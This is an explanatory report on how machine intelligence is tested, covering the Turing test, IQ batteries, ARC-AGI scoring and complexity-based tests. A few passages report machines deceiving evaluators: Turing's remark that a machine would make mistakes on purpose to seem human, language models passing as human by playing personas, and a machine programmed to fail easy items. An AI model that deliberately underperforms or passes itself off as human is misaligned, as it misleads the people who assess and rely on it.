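# Measuring machine intelligence without a human yardstick: graded, factorial and automated tests

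## The Turing test and the requirements for something better

A test of machine intelligence uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour on a set of tasks to infer what the system can do more generally. Psychologists have tested people this way for over a century, and most tests of machines depend on humans in some way. Humans may supply the behaviour the machine must imitate, the judges, the tasks, the list of abilities to test, or the unit of the score. A measure that depends on humans in any of these five ways is anthropocentric, though the consequences differ considerably among the five.

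In 2000 José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist now at the University of Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València, published "Beyond the Turing Test". The paper listed five properties that a proper test of intelligence should have. Twenty years later he added that machines should also do the judging. Both proposals start from the faults of the Turing test, the oldest and best-known test in the field.

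This report uses four terms from testing. An item is one question, problem or environment in a test. A benchmark is a collection of items that researchers use to compare systems. A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives much the same result, and valid if the score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. A test can be reliable without being valid, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading every time but doesn't measure the temperature.

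### Imitator, reference and judge

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game for three players. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who puts written questions to both and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

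Later readers dropped the part of Turing's game about men and women. In the standard version, as Hernández-Orallo explains in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), the imitator is a computer pretending to be human, the reference is a real person, and the judge is a second person who decides which of the two is the impostor. Designers have changed these roles in many ways. In BotPrize, a competition inside the video game Unreal Tournament, the imitator had to play like a human instead of talking like one. In a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, the judge is a machine and there is no human reference.

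Turing used the game to make an argument. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a more precise one and then answered nine objections to the idea of intelligent machines. He responded to the suggestion of simply running the experiment by saying that the issue was whether imaginable computers would do well, not whether existing ones would. He did predict that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Many people have since read this as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the figure belongs to a separate prediction and not to the criterion. The chapter *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)* reproduces a passage in which Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, remembered the paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to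 philosophy but as propaganda". Turing's use of the phrase "our test" in answering one objection complicates this reading, but the philosopher Aaron Sloman, whom Hernández-Orallo quotes, considers it an occasional slip.

Turing's paper raises the objection that a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so lose the imitation game. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one" and answers only that it does not apply to a machine that plays well. Passing would therefore be some evidence of intelligence, while failing would leave the question open. This does not harm an argument about whether intelligent machines are possible, but it is a serious defect in a measuring instrument because failures cannot be interpreted.

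### The faults of the game as an instrument

The imitation game rewards a machine for resembling a human, which can conflict with performing well. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, Turing says that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

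In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report a similar result for large language models, programs that produce text after training on enormous quantities of it. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then judged which was the person. According to *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to play a particular human character, and in 36 per cent when it was not. The figure was 23 per cent for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and 21 per cent for the far more capable GPT-4o. The score does not track intelligence, because it was about the same for ELIZA and GPT-4o and doubled for GPT-4.5 when the instructions changed. Benjamin Bergen's explanation was that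 the successful models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues give another, more abstract reason to distrust imitation. The difficulty of imitating something is not proportional to its intelligence. Some quite unintelligent programs are harder to imitate than many intelligent ones because their behaviour is complicated.

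The Turing test also gives only a pass or a fail. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, compared it with a "Rock Test" on which anyone who can lift a 5,000-pound rock counts as strong. The criterion is correct, but no human will ever meet it, so it cannot distinguish strong people from weak ones. For more than seventy years the Turing test had the same defect, because every machine failed it. Now several systems pass, and the result still does not distinguish between them.

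One might reply that the share of judges a machine fools is a number, and so a degree. The trouble is what the number depends on. When an imitator fools a judge, as Hernández-Orallo observes, either the imitator is good or the judge is bad (or both), and the result alone does not settle which. The published figures vary accordingly:

- In an online version with over 1.5 million players, which *Who are you?* summarises, people had two minutes with a single partner. They identified the partner correctly in 68 per cent of games overall and in 60 per cent of games against a machine.
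- In the Finnish-language experiment of *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges ended 36 games with 17 correct decisions, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided. Subtracting the wrong from the correct and dividing by all 36 gives 0.03, where zero is chance.
- Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, kept three players and removed the time limit. Only one participant mistook the language model for a human.

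Temtsin suspects that short time limits explain the passes elsewhere. That may be part of it, but the San Diego researchers also ran a 15-minute version, and UC San Diego reports that models could pass as human in conversations of that length too. The experiments also differ in model, instructions, language and number of players, so they can't show which difference changed the result. The rate depends on the machine, instructions, rival, judge and time limit, but only the machine is being tested. This is roughly what Hernández-Orallo means when he says that the interaction is too open-ended for good reliability.

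The Turing test's openness is an advantage because an interrogator can ask about anything. Turing's own examples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the test can cover a broader set of tasks than an ordinary IQ test. But it produces only a single decision. A judge may spot the machine by its poor arithmetic, a gap in its knowledge or an odd tone, and the result doesn't show which. An engineer who wanted to know what to improve would have to go back to the transcripts.

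Finally, the test needs people every time it is run. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) said that the test's faults include being impossible to automate and taking too long. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with humans on six tasks, such as captioning images and estimating colours. They needed 636 people to provide the human behaviour and 1,916 more to act as judges.

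### Five requirements, and a sixth

The requirements of 2000 answer these faults fairly directly. As Hernández-Orallo restates them, a measure of intelligence should be:

- Non-Boolean. The result is a degree instead of a pass or a fail, which makes it a graded measure.
- Factorial. The measure reports several distinct abilities instead of one total.
- Non-anthropomorphic. Humans are not the reference against which the machine comes out well or badly. In 2020 he writes "non-anthropocentric" for the same idea.
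- Computational. The measure treats intelligence as some kind of information processing, so that its definition can use the terms of computation instead of pointing at things clever people do.
- Meaningful. The testers know what they are measuring. A number that merely goes up when systems improve does not meet this requirement.

His own attempt to satisfy them was the C-test, a set of sequences to continue whose difficulty follows from a mathematical definition.

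In 2020, Hernández-Orallo added concerns about human judges. By then AI systems were producing translations, captions and images that no simple formula could score, so researchers had gone back to asking people to judge them. He lists the resulting problems as subjectivity, bias, poor reliability and the difficulty of judging at scale, and he expects them to worsen as the tasks get harder. He argues that training improves human judges only up to a limit set by their mental resources and motivation, and that machines might get past that limit.

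Hernández-Orallo took the model for this from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces, say, images of birds while a second learns to tell them from photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. The second program is the one that matters for testing. In what he calls Turing testing, a machine judge questions both a real reference and an imitator, chooses each question based on the answers so far, and learns from its errors. In adversarial testing, he removes the reference, and the machine looks for questions that are neither very easy nor very hard for the system under test, because these reveal the most about it. Adversarial testing needs its own scale because there is nothing left to imitate, so the requirements from 2000 apply again.

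A test with a machine judge can still depend on humans. A CAPTCHA, for example, runs without a human judge but exists to recognise human behaviour. The choice of machine also matters. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. This result is evidence mainly against using a general-purpose chatbot as a judge, whereas Hernández-Orallo had in mind a judge that learns the task. The ten AI judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues come closer to that, at least on some tasks, since the earlier version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), lists classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort things into categories.

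### Three familiar tests

A test that meets one requirement does not necessarily meet the others. The table illustrates this by comparing the Turing test with three other tests that most readers will know.

| | Graded | Factorial | Free of a human reference | Computational | Known meaning | Machine judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | No | No | No | No | In dispute | No |
| Human IQ battery | Yes | Yes | No | No | For people | In part |
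| Multiple-choice benchmark | Yes | Usually not | No | No | Often unclear | Yes |
| Chess rating | Yes | No | Yes, if only programs play | The rules of chess only | Yes, for chess | Yes |

An IQ battery is a group of subtests, for instance on vocabulary, number series and spatial puzzles, with a score for each and a total. It is therefore graded and factorial, but it is also based on humans. Psychologists chose the tasks, derived the list of abilities from the results of human test-takers, and set the unit by the spread of scores in a human population, usually with 100 as the average. These choices are suitable for testing people but quickly cause problems with machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, discuss a program designed around the observation that most IQ questions come in a small number of formats, such as filling in a missing number. Hernández-Orallo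 and colleagues explain that such programs can do well because IQ tests sample narrow abilities on the assumption that these reflect ability across a broad range of tasks, which may hold for humans but fail for anything else.

With a multiple-choice benchmark, software compares each answer with a key, so the scoring needs nobody. The usual result is an average, which Hernández-Orallo writes in a general form:

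Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, M the set of items, p(μ) the weight of item μ, and R(π, μ) the system's result on that item. E stands for the expected result, since a system may answer differently on different attempts, and the sum runs over every item in M. With equal weights and right-or-wrong marking, Φ is the proportion correct. The score depends on π, M and p together, so changing the items or their weights can change the score of an unchanged system. The score also combines many abilities into one figure. Publishers often break the total down by school subject, but a history question may require reading, memory and inference, so a history score does not measure a single ability. In most cases, people also wrote both the questions and the answer key.

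Chess ratings come closest to a measure that needs no people. The rules decide who has won, programs can play one another unattended, and the Elo system turns the results into ratings that predict future scores. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about 76 per cent of the points available in their games. But the rating covers only chess, and it is relative. The prediction depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change it. Hernández-Orallo points out that if two tournaments between programs have no players in common, their results cannot show whether the field has progressed.

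## Why humans may be a poor yardstick, and why some keep them

Few domains are as tidy as chess. Most tests of machines use humans in at least one of the five roles below, and an objection to one role often doesn't apply to the other four.

| Role | What humans supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model to imitate | The behaviour that the machine has to reproduce | The Turing test |
| Judge | The verdict on each answer | People rating machine translations |
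| Source of tasks and correct answers | The questions and the answer key | Photographs that people have labelled |
| Source of the list of abilities | The headings under which results appear | The vocabulary and spatial subtests of an IQ battery |
| Unit | The quantity against which testers express a score | A "human level" line on a chart |

People can fill several of these roles in a single test. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs for testing image recognition, people supplied the correct answers by labelling the photographs. They also serve as the unit, because charts of progress usually show average human accuracy as a horizontal line.

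The case against using humans as the reference has four premises: human performance covers a range, using human answers as the standard limits how high a machine can score, scores above the human level lack meaning, and people misunderstand unfamiliar ways of solving a task.

### Human performance is a spread

A horizontal line for human performance shows a single score, but people's scores vary. As Hernández-Orallo notes, the line may come from one expert or from a sample of people. *VISTA* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in AI systems, lists very different human references for four benchmarks. For GameWorld, the reference is the weaker of two computer science graduate students. For AI GameStore, it is the median of 106 people recruited online. Baby Vision used 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and ARC-AGI-3 used 486 members of the public.

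The human score also depends on how people take the test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for visual question answering, in which the test-taker answers a question about an image. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took the test. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

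Kang and colleagues then gave people 960 two-choice questions about images, drawn from ten benchmarks. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, about long enough to get the gist of a scene, or for as long as they wanted, and they got the question either before or after the image. Their accuracy was 66.9 per cent when they had only a glimpse and got the question afterwards, and 81.0 per cent when they got the question first and had unlimited time. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people in the hardest condition but only 6 beat those in the easiest.

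An 80-millisecond glimpse is an extreme condition and would be an odd basis for a benchmark's official human score. Among participants who set their own pace, knowing the question in advance made a difference of only about 5 points. But of the three published human scores that Kang and colleagues could compare with their own, two were higher by much more than 5 points. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human accuracy of 98.95 per cent. Participants in the easiest condition of the new study scored 60.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Kang and colleagues fixed the size of the images, so some details may have been too small to make out, which may explain much of the gap. They add that the original scores were only meant to show that people could do the tasks.

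*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, tells developers to state how many people took part in a human comparison, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. A developer with no human comparison has to explain why. With these details, readers would know which people a model was compared with, but they would still have to decide whether those were the right people.

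Researchers can also ignore the spread and compare machines with an idealised person, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of grammar tests, where researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a language model while dismissing human mistakes as slips that don't reflect what people know.

These problems make humans a less reliable unit of measurement. They matter much less when humans are a source of tasks, because a question can be good even if people vary widely in how well they answer it. Human results can also be useful without a single human baseline. Kang and colleagues compared which questions people and models got wrong, and found that models that process the image and the question separately tended to fail on the same items as people who had only glimpsed the image.

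### Above the human line

When people write the answer key, their mistakes become part of it. Suppose people have mislabelled 2 photographs out of 100. A system that recognises every photograph correctly will score 98, and one that repeats the two mistakes but gets the rest right will score 100. Hernández-Orallo therefore asks what superhuman vision could mean on a test like CIFAR-10. A system can beat the average person there only because the average person disagrees with the people who made the labels.

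A system scored against an answer key can do better than most people on some questions, but it cannot score higher than the key allows. In the study by Kang and colleagues, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even in the easiest condition.

Other tests do allow scores far above any human's, but those scores are hard to interpret. Hernández-Orallo's example is a system that reached the maximum score in Pac-Man, 999,990 points. That is about 4 times the best human score he cites (266,330) and about 64 times the human average (15,693).

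Neither ratio measures intelligence, because the game's designers chose the points arbitrarily. If they had given every player 100,000 points for starting, nobody would play differently, but the ratio to the best human would fall from about 4 to 3, and the ratio to the average human from about 64 to 9.5. The ratios also can't show how much better the machine might get, since it has already reached the maximum score.

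Hernández-Orallo distinguishes four situations that can arise when a system reaches human performance:

- Ceiling. The test can't register anything better than a human, either because humans supply the truth or because the test measures likeness to humans. The Turing test is an example.
- Projectional. The score can keep rising, but the extra points have no clear meaning, as in Pac-Man.
- Transitional. Testers can extend the test with harder versions of the same items. With ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they can add blur or visual noise.
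- Universal. The task never depended on human performance. In brain cancer diagnosis, the correct answer is whether the patient develops cancer within, say, five years, whatever the doctors predicted.

The transitional case only partly removes the human ceiling. A blurred photograph of a dog is harder to recognise, but its label still comes from someone who saw the sharp version. The universal case removes the ceiling because its correct answers don't depend on humans, but such answers alone don't make a scale. Hernández-Orallo says that testers also need units with a known meaning and an explanation of what makes one case harder than another.

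Researchers have often chosen a simpler solution, replacing a benchmark once machines match human scores on it. SQuAD 2.0 replaced the reading test SQuAD 1.1, and SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a broader language benchmark. Each replacement restores a gap between people and machines, but somebody has to keep finding tasks that people can do and machines can't. Hernández-Orallo sees a conundrum in testing beyond the human level, because human designers would have to come up with problems that humans can't solve, and they may not be very good at this.

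### Misreading unfamiliar methods

The fourth premise concerns inferring an ability from a score. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, from competence. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, while one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers readily suspect language models of succeeding without competence but seldom consider that they may fail despite having it.

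They call the first error auxiliary oversight: assuming that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack that competence, when something else may have caused the failure. In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

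A model may also fail because it cannot do enough computation before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state over a variable number of steps before it answers. One item asked what was too big when somebody needed larger jars for some glow sticks. The model favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. In another case, networks that had learned a general method for a form of addition still made errors for a while because answers memorised earlier in training interfered with it.

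The second error, mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a model is competent when it succeeds, merely because it reaches the answer differently from humans. A system with a general procedure for addition can add, however strange the procedure would look to a person. A system that has only memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it will fail on a sum that isn't in the table.

The danger is that a sympathetic researcher will find an excuse for every failure. Millière and Rathkopf try to prevent this by requiring the researcher to identify a factor that actually lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the competence being tested. The second condition can be hard to apply. Language models do well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but Lewis and Mitchell found that they did worse when the puzzle used an alphabet in scrambled order. Webb and colleagues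 replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models do badly without tools. The scores alone can't show whether keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy or just something this test happens to need. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the models for the mechanism responsible, which may help but won't decide how to define analogy.

They also consider the objection that human cognition is the only proper yardstick for language models, since only humans indisputably think with language and the models learn from human text. They reply that researchers have to start with human competences but can use them to guide the search instead of requiring a machine to have them. As researchers learn how the models work, they may end up with a different list of competences. Of the arguments against the human reference, this one most directly concerns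 the list of abilities.

### Chollet's case for a human frame

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, accepts much of this criticism but still thinks a human frame of reference is necessary. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) calls human judges unreliable and the Turing test a red herring. He also argues that a test that works for people can fail for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. This inference doesn't hold for a machine, because experimenters can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by giving the machine unlimited built-in knowledge or training data.

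Chollet denies that the chess machine is intelligent because skill at chess, however the machine acquired it, is no evidence that it could learn anything else. Millière and Rathkopf make much the same point with their table of sums. Chollet's view may look like mechanistic chauvinism, since the machine does what an intelligent person does, but he doesn't object to its method for being unlike ours.

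Chollet concludes that a test should measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. His definition has four main ingredients besides skill itself:

- Scope is the set of tasks over which the tester wants to measure intelligence.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system has before it starts learning.
- Experience is the relevant information that it receives while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from what the system has already met.

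In simplified form, the measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks in the scope of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

If two systems reach the same skill on the same task from the same priors, the one that needed half the experience is more intelligent. Chollet defines these quantities with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the computer programs that produce it.

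The argument for a human frame of reference starts from the premise that a system can be general only relative to some set of problems. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, no learning or search method does better than any other. Chollet thinks the same is true of people, whose intelligence is broad but fits the kinds of problems humans have faced. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but bad at finding a long one, although a computer scientist would consider the two problems very similar.

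A tester has to choose which tasks to cover. Chollet argues that tasks relevant to humans are the only ones we can currently approach and assess meaningfully. If the problems were wholly alien to us, we wouldn't know which ones to include or what would count as doing well. He therefore rejects attempts to rank all systems on one absolute scale, such as universal intelligence, which averages a system's success over all computable environments.

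The first step of this argument is sound, because every average needs weights and somebody has to choose them. The second step depends on what "relevant to humans" means. If it means tasks that people care about, brain cancer diagnosis is in scope, even though the patient's later health determines the correct answer and a machine could far outperform every doctor. If it means tasks that people can do, human ability again becomes the ceiling. Chollet's argument supports the first reading but, as far as I can see, not the second.

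The two sides' arguments mostly concern different roles for humans in testing. The spread of human performance and the Pac-Man ratios count against using humans as the unit of measurement, the problem of labels against using them as the source of correct answers, and mechanistic chauvinism against using them as the model to imitate. Chollet defends using humans as the source of tasks, and his argument extends to the list of abilities only if the choice of tasks determines that list. It doesn't support using human judges, whom he rejects, or a human unit. The two sides do disagree about tasks, because Chollet thinks we can't usefully go beyond human tasks and Hernández-Orallo thinks we eventually have to.

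### A human-referenced test at full marks

The ARC tests put Chollet's ideas into practice, and the latest version also uses human performance as its unit of measurement. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. At least two people had solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, but *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average human score as 60 per cent. GPT-6.2 therefore scores well above the average person on that test, but below the 100 per cent that a group of people can reach by combining their correct answers.

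ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games assume only basic knowledge of objects, geometry, physics and agents, which psychologists think people have from early in life (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people finished it.

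The score compares the number of actions that a system takes with the number that people took. For each level of a game:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the system takes and h is the human baseline, the median among people who completed that level. A system that matches the baseline scores 1. One that takes twice as many actions scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100 per cent.

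The human baseline excludes players who failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, 145 of which (about 42 per cent) reached the end. Completion ranged from every player in one game to only 2 of 14 in another, and in 15 of the games fewer than half of the players finished. The games are "100 per cent solvable by humans" in the sense that at least one person solved each game, but the typical tester would have scored well below 100. The organisers have also changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median, because a single lucky run could distort the earlier measure.

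At launch, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Part of the gap between this and the human figure comes from the scoring. The organisers stopped a model when it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model that needed six times as many on every level would have scored 0 instead of nearly 3 per cent. They call this effect negligible, and it is on a scale of 100, but readers can't tell from a score below 1 per cent whether a model needed more actions or couldn't solve the levels at all.

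The scores then rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results table lists the 100 per cent figure, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the adapted setup. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 per cent for the standard setup.

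The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The dispute over this difference began in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the model's low official score to the loss of its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

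This looks like a case of auxiliary oversight, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize answered that a uniform setup makes comparisons fair. That is a good reason to compare models with one another this way, but it doesn't make the comparison with people fair. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

Some programs give a model too much help. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 on its own and 97.1 per cent inside a program that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0 with or without the program. The launch paper reasonably concludes that such a program may reflect the researchers' intelligence more than the model's. The adapted setup is less open to this objection because it preserves the model's reasoning and adds no strategy for the games.

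A full score shows that the system learned a set of unfamiliar games in about as few actions as the median successful human, or fewer. This is a substantial result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisers had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

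The score doesn't show how far above the baseline a system is. GPT-6 Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average, but a system that only just matched people throughout would also get 100. This is Hernández-Orallo's ceiling, and the designers built it in. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 complained that the metric was close to a binary test of whether a system matches the best human. That is an overstatement, because the baseline is a median and slower systems get partial credit, but momom2 is right that the score doesn't show superhuman performance. The action counts do, and because they have a natural zero, unlike Pac-Man points, they can be meaningfully compared as ratios, such as "half as many actions".

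However, this comparison covers only actions. The successful run of GPT-6 Astra cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Machines are ahead of people on actions but behind on cost, and neither is the obvious measure of intelligence.

A full score is also weak evidence about tasks outside the test. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra meets this definition, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agrees that success on ARC is impressive but does not prove general intelligence, and considers the key open question to be how robust the model's abilities are.

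The ARC-AGI-3 score also departs from Chollet's own definition, which divides by priors and experience, because it counts only the actions taken during the game. A system that had practised on a million similar games would get the same credit as one that had never seen anything like them. The organisers think that leading models had, by accident or design, trained on material resembling the earlier ARC tests, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning without being told it. For ARC-AGI-3 they keep most of the games private and make them unlike the public ones. This makes memorisation much harder, but it doesn't measure the experience a model brings. Human players also bring experience, in many cases including years of video games, and the score doesn't count that either.

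## Defining intelligence by computation instead of by human behaviour

Chollet's formula and Hernández-Orallo's C-test are both based on algorithmic information theory, which interests test designers because it can rank tasks by complexity before anyone has attempted them. IQ test designers, by contrast, usually learn which questions are hard by counting how many people get them wrong.

### Complexity as the length of a program

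The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the string, p is a binary program, l(p) is the program's length in bits, and U is the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs p. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because there are far more long strings than short programs to produce them.

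K depends on the reference machine U. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, so changing U adds at most the length of the imitating program to K, and that length is the same for every string. The addition hardly matters for a very long string, but for a short one, such as a question in an intelligence test, it can exceed the string's complexity.

A more serious difficulty is that no procedure can calculate K for every string. To show that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Leonid Levin's variant, written Kt, avoids this by adding a charge for running time:

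Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log time(p) : U(p) = x }

Time here means the number of computation steps, so a faster computer does not make a string simpler. With logarithms to base 2, a 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 10 + 10 = 20. A 15-bit program that prints the same string in 8 steps scores 15 + 3 = 18, which is better because lower scores are better, even though the program is longer. Counting time also makes the search finite, though it may still be very long. Once you have found a program that scores 20, you can ignore every program longer than 20 bits and stop each shorter one when its running time takes its score over 20.

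### Letter series with one defensible answer

IQ tests often ask what comes next in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8, where the expected answer is 10. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and then gives 58. The four numbers alone therefore don't rule out 58. We prefer 10 because its rule is simpler. In doing so we apply Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best.

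The C-test makes Occam's razor part of its answer key. As Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), a computer produces the series, and the design works roughly like this:

1. Find the simplest program that generates a series of letters. Its Kt complexity is the item's k.
2. Keep the series only if the pattern accounts for every letter shown, with no exceptions.
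3. Discard the series if another exception-free pattern of similar complexity also fits, because that pattern might continue differently.
4. Arrange the surviving series in order of k and leave one letter for the test-taker to supply.

In one item with k = 12, the test-taker sees a, a, z, c, y, e, x and must give the next letter. The letters in odd positions are a, z, y, x, which run backwards through the alphabet, wrapping from a to z. Those in even positions are a, c, e, which skip one letter each time. The missing letter is in the eighth position, so the answer is g. An easier item, with k = 9, is a, d, g, j, where one rule (move forward three letters) gives m. Other items have a gap in the middle. In a, y, w, _, w, u, w, u, s, with k = 13, the letters form groups of three, each starting two letters earlier than the last, so the missing letter is y.

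Hernández-Orallo and a colleague gave the C-test to a group of people who also took some IQ tests. They used items from k = 7 to k = 14 because easier ones looked trivial and harder ones challenged even the designers, so human ability still determined which part of the theoretical scale they used. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that the scores correlated strongly with the IQ results, but they call the experimental procedure amateur and concede that many other difficult tasks would show such a correlation. The trial is therefore some evidence that the C-test measures part of what IQ tests measure in people, but it is not evidence about machines.

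### The program that passed IQ tests

In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe published a program that took IQ tests. It was an undergraduate project, about a quarter of a semester's work, with about 960 lines of Perl and a list of 25,143 words. The program looked for a few kinds of series, such as numbers that rise by a fixed amount, double each time or equal the sum of the previous two (a Fibonacci sequence). It used the word list for questions about adding a prefix or suffix. For question formats it couldn't handle, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from guessing. It still scored above the human average of 100 on some of the tests.

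The program also scored slightly better than people on the C-test, a result that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe as a "fatal torpedo" for their research plan. The designers had calculated the complexity of each series correctly. But the C-test had the same weakness as an IQ test, because it sampled a narrow ability that correlates with general ability in people but not necessarily in machines. Replacing human difficulty ratings with a mathematical scale had not broadened the set of tasks.

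In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to have their systems take a new battery of IQ tests. His immediate target was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that IQ tests would be more informative than a quiz show, and that psychologists could easily find questions that the Perl program would fail. But they predicted the same race as with CAPTCHAs, in which programmers would improve their programs and testers would have to find new questions. The testers would then be choosing questions because machines failed them, rather than because the questions measured intelligence.

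Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also object that an IQ places one person among other people, but there is no comparable population of machines, and an "average machine" means nothing. A programmer could program a machine to fail the easy items and pass the hard ones. They therefore argue that item difficulty has to come from theory, and that a test for an unknown machine has to be universal, meaning valid for people, animals and machines. They accept that such a test may be less precise than one made for a known kind of subject.

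### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's work already offered a broader set of tasks. They condensed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward takes the place of instructions, much as food does when we train an animal, so the agent doesn't need to understand language.

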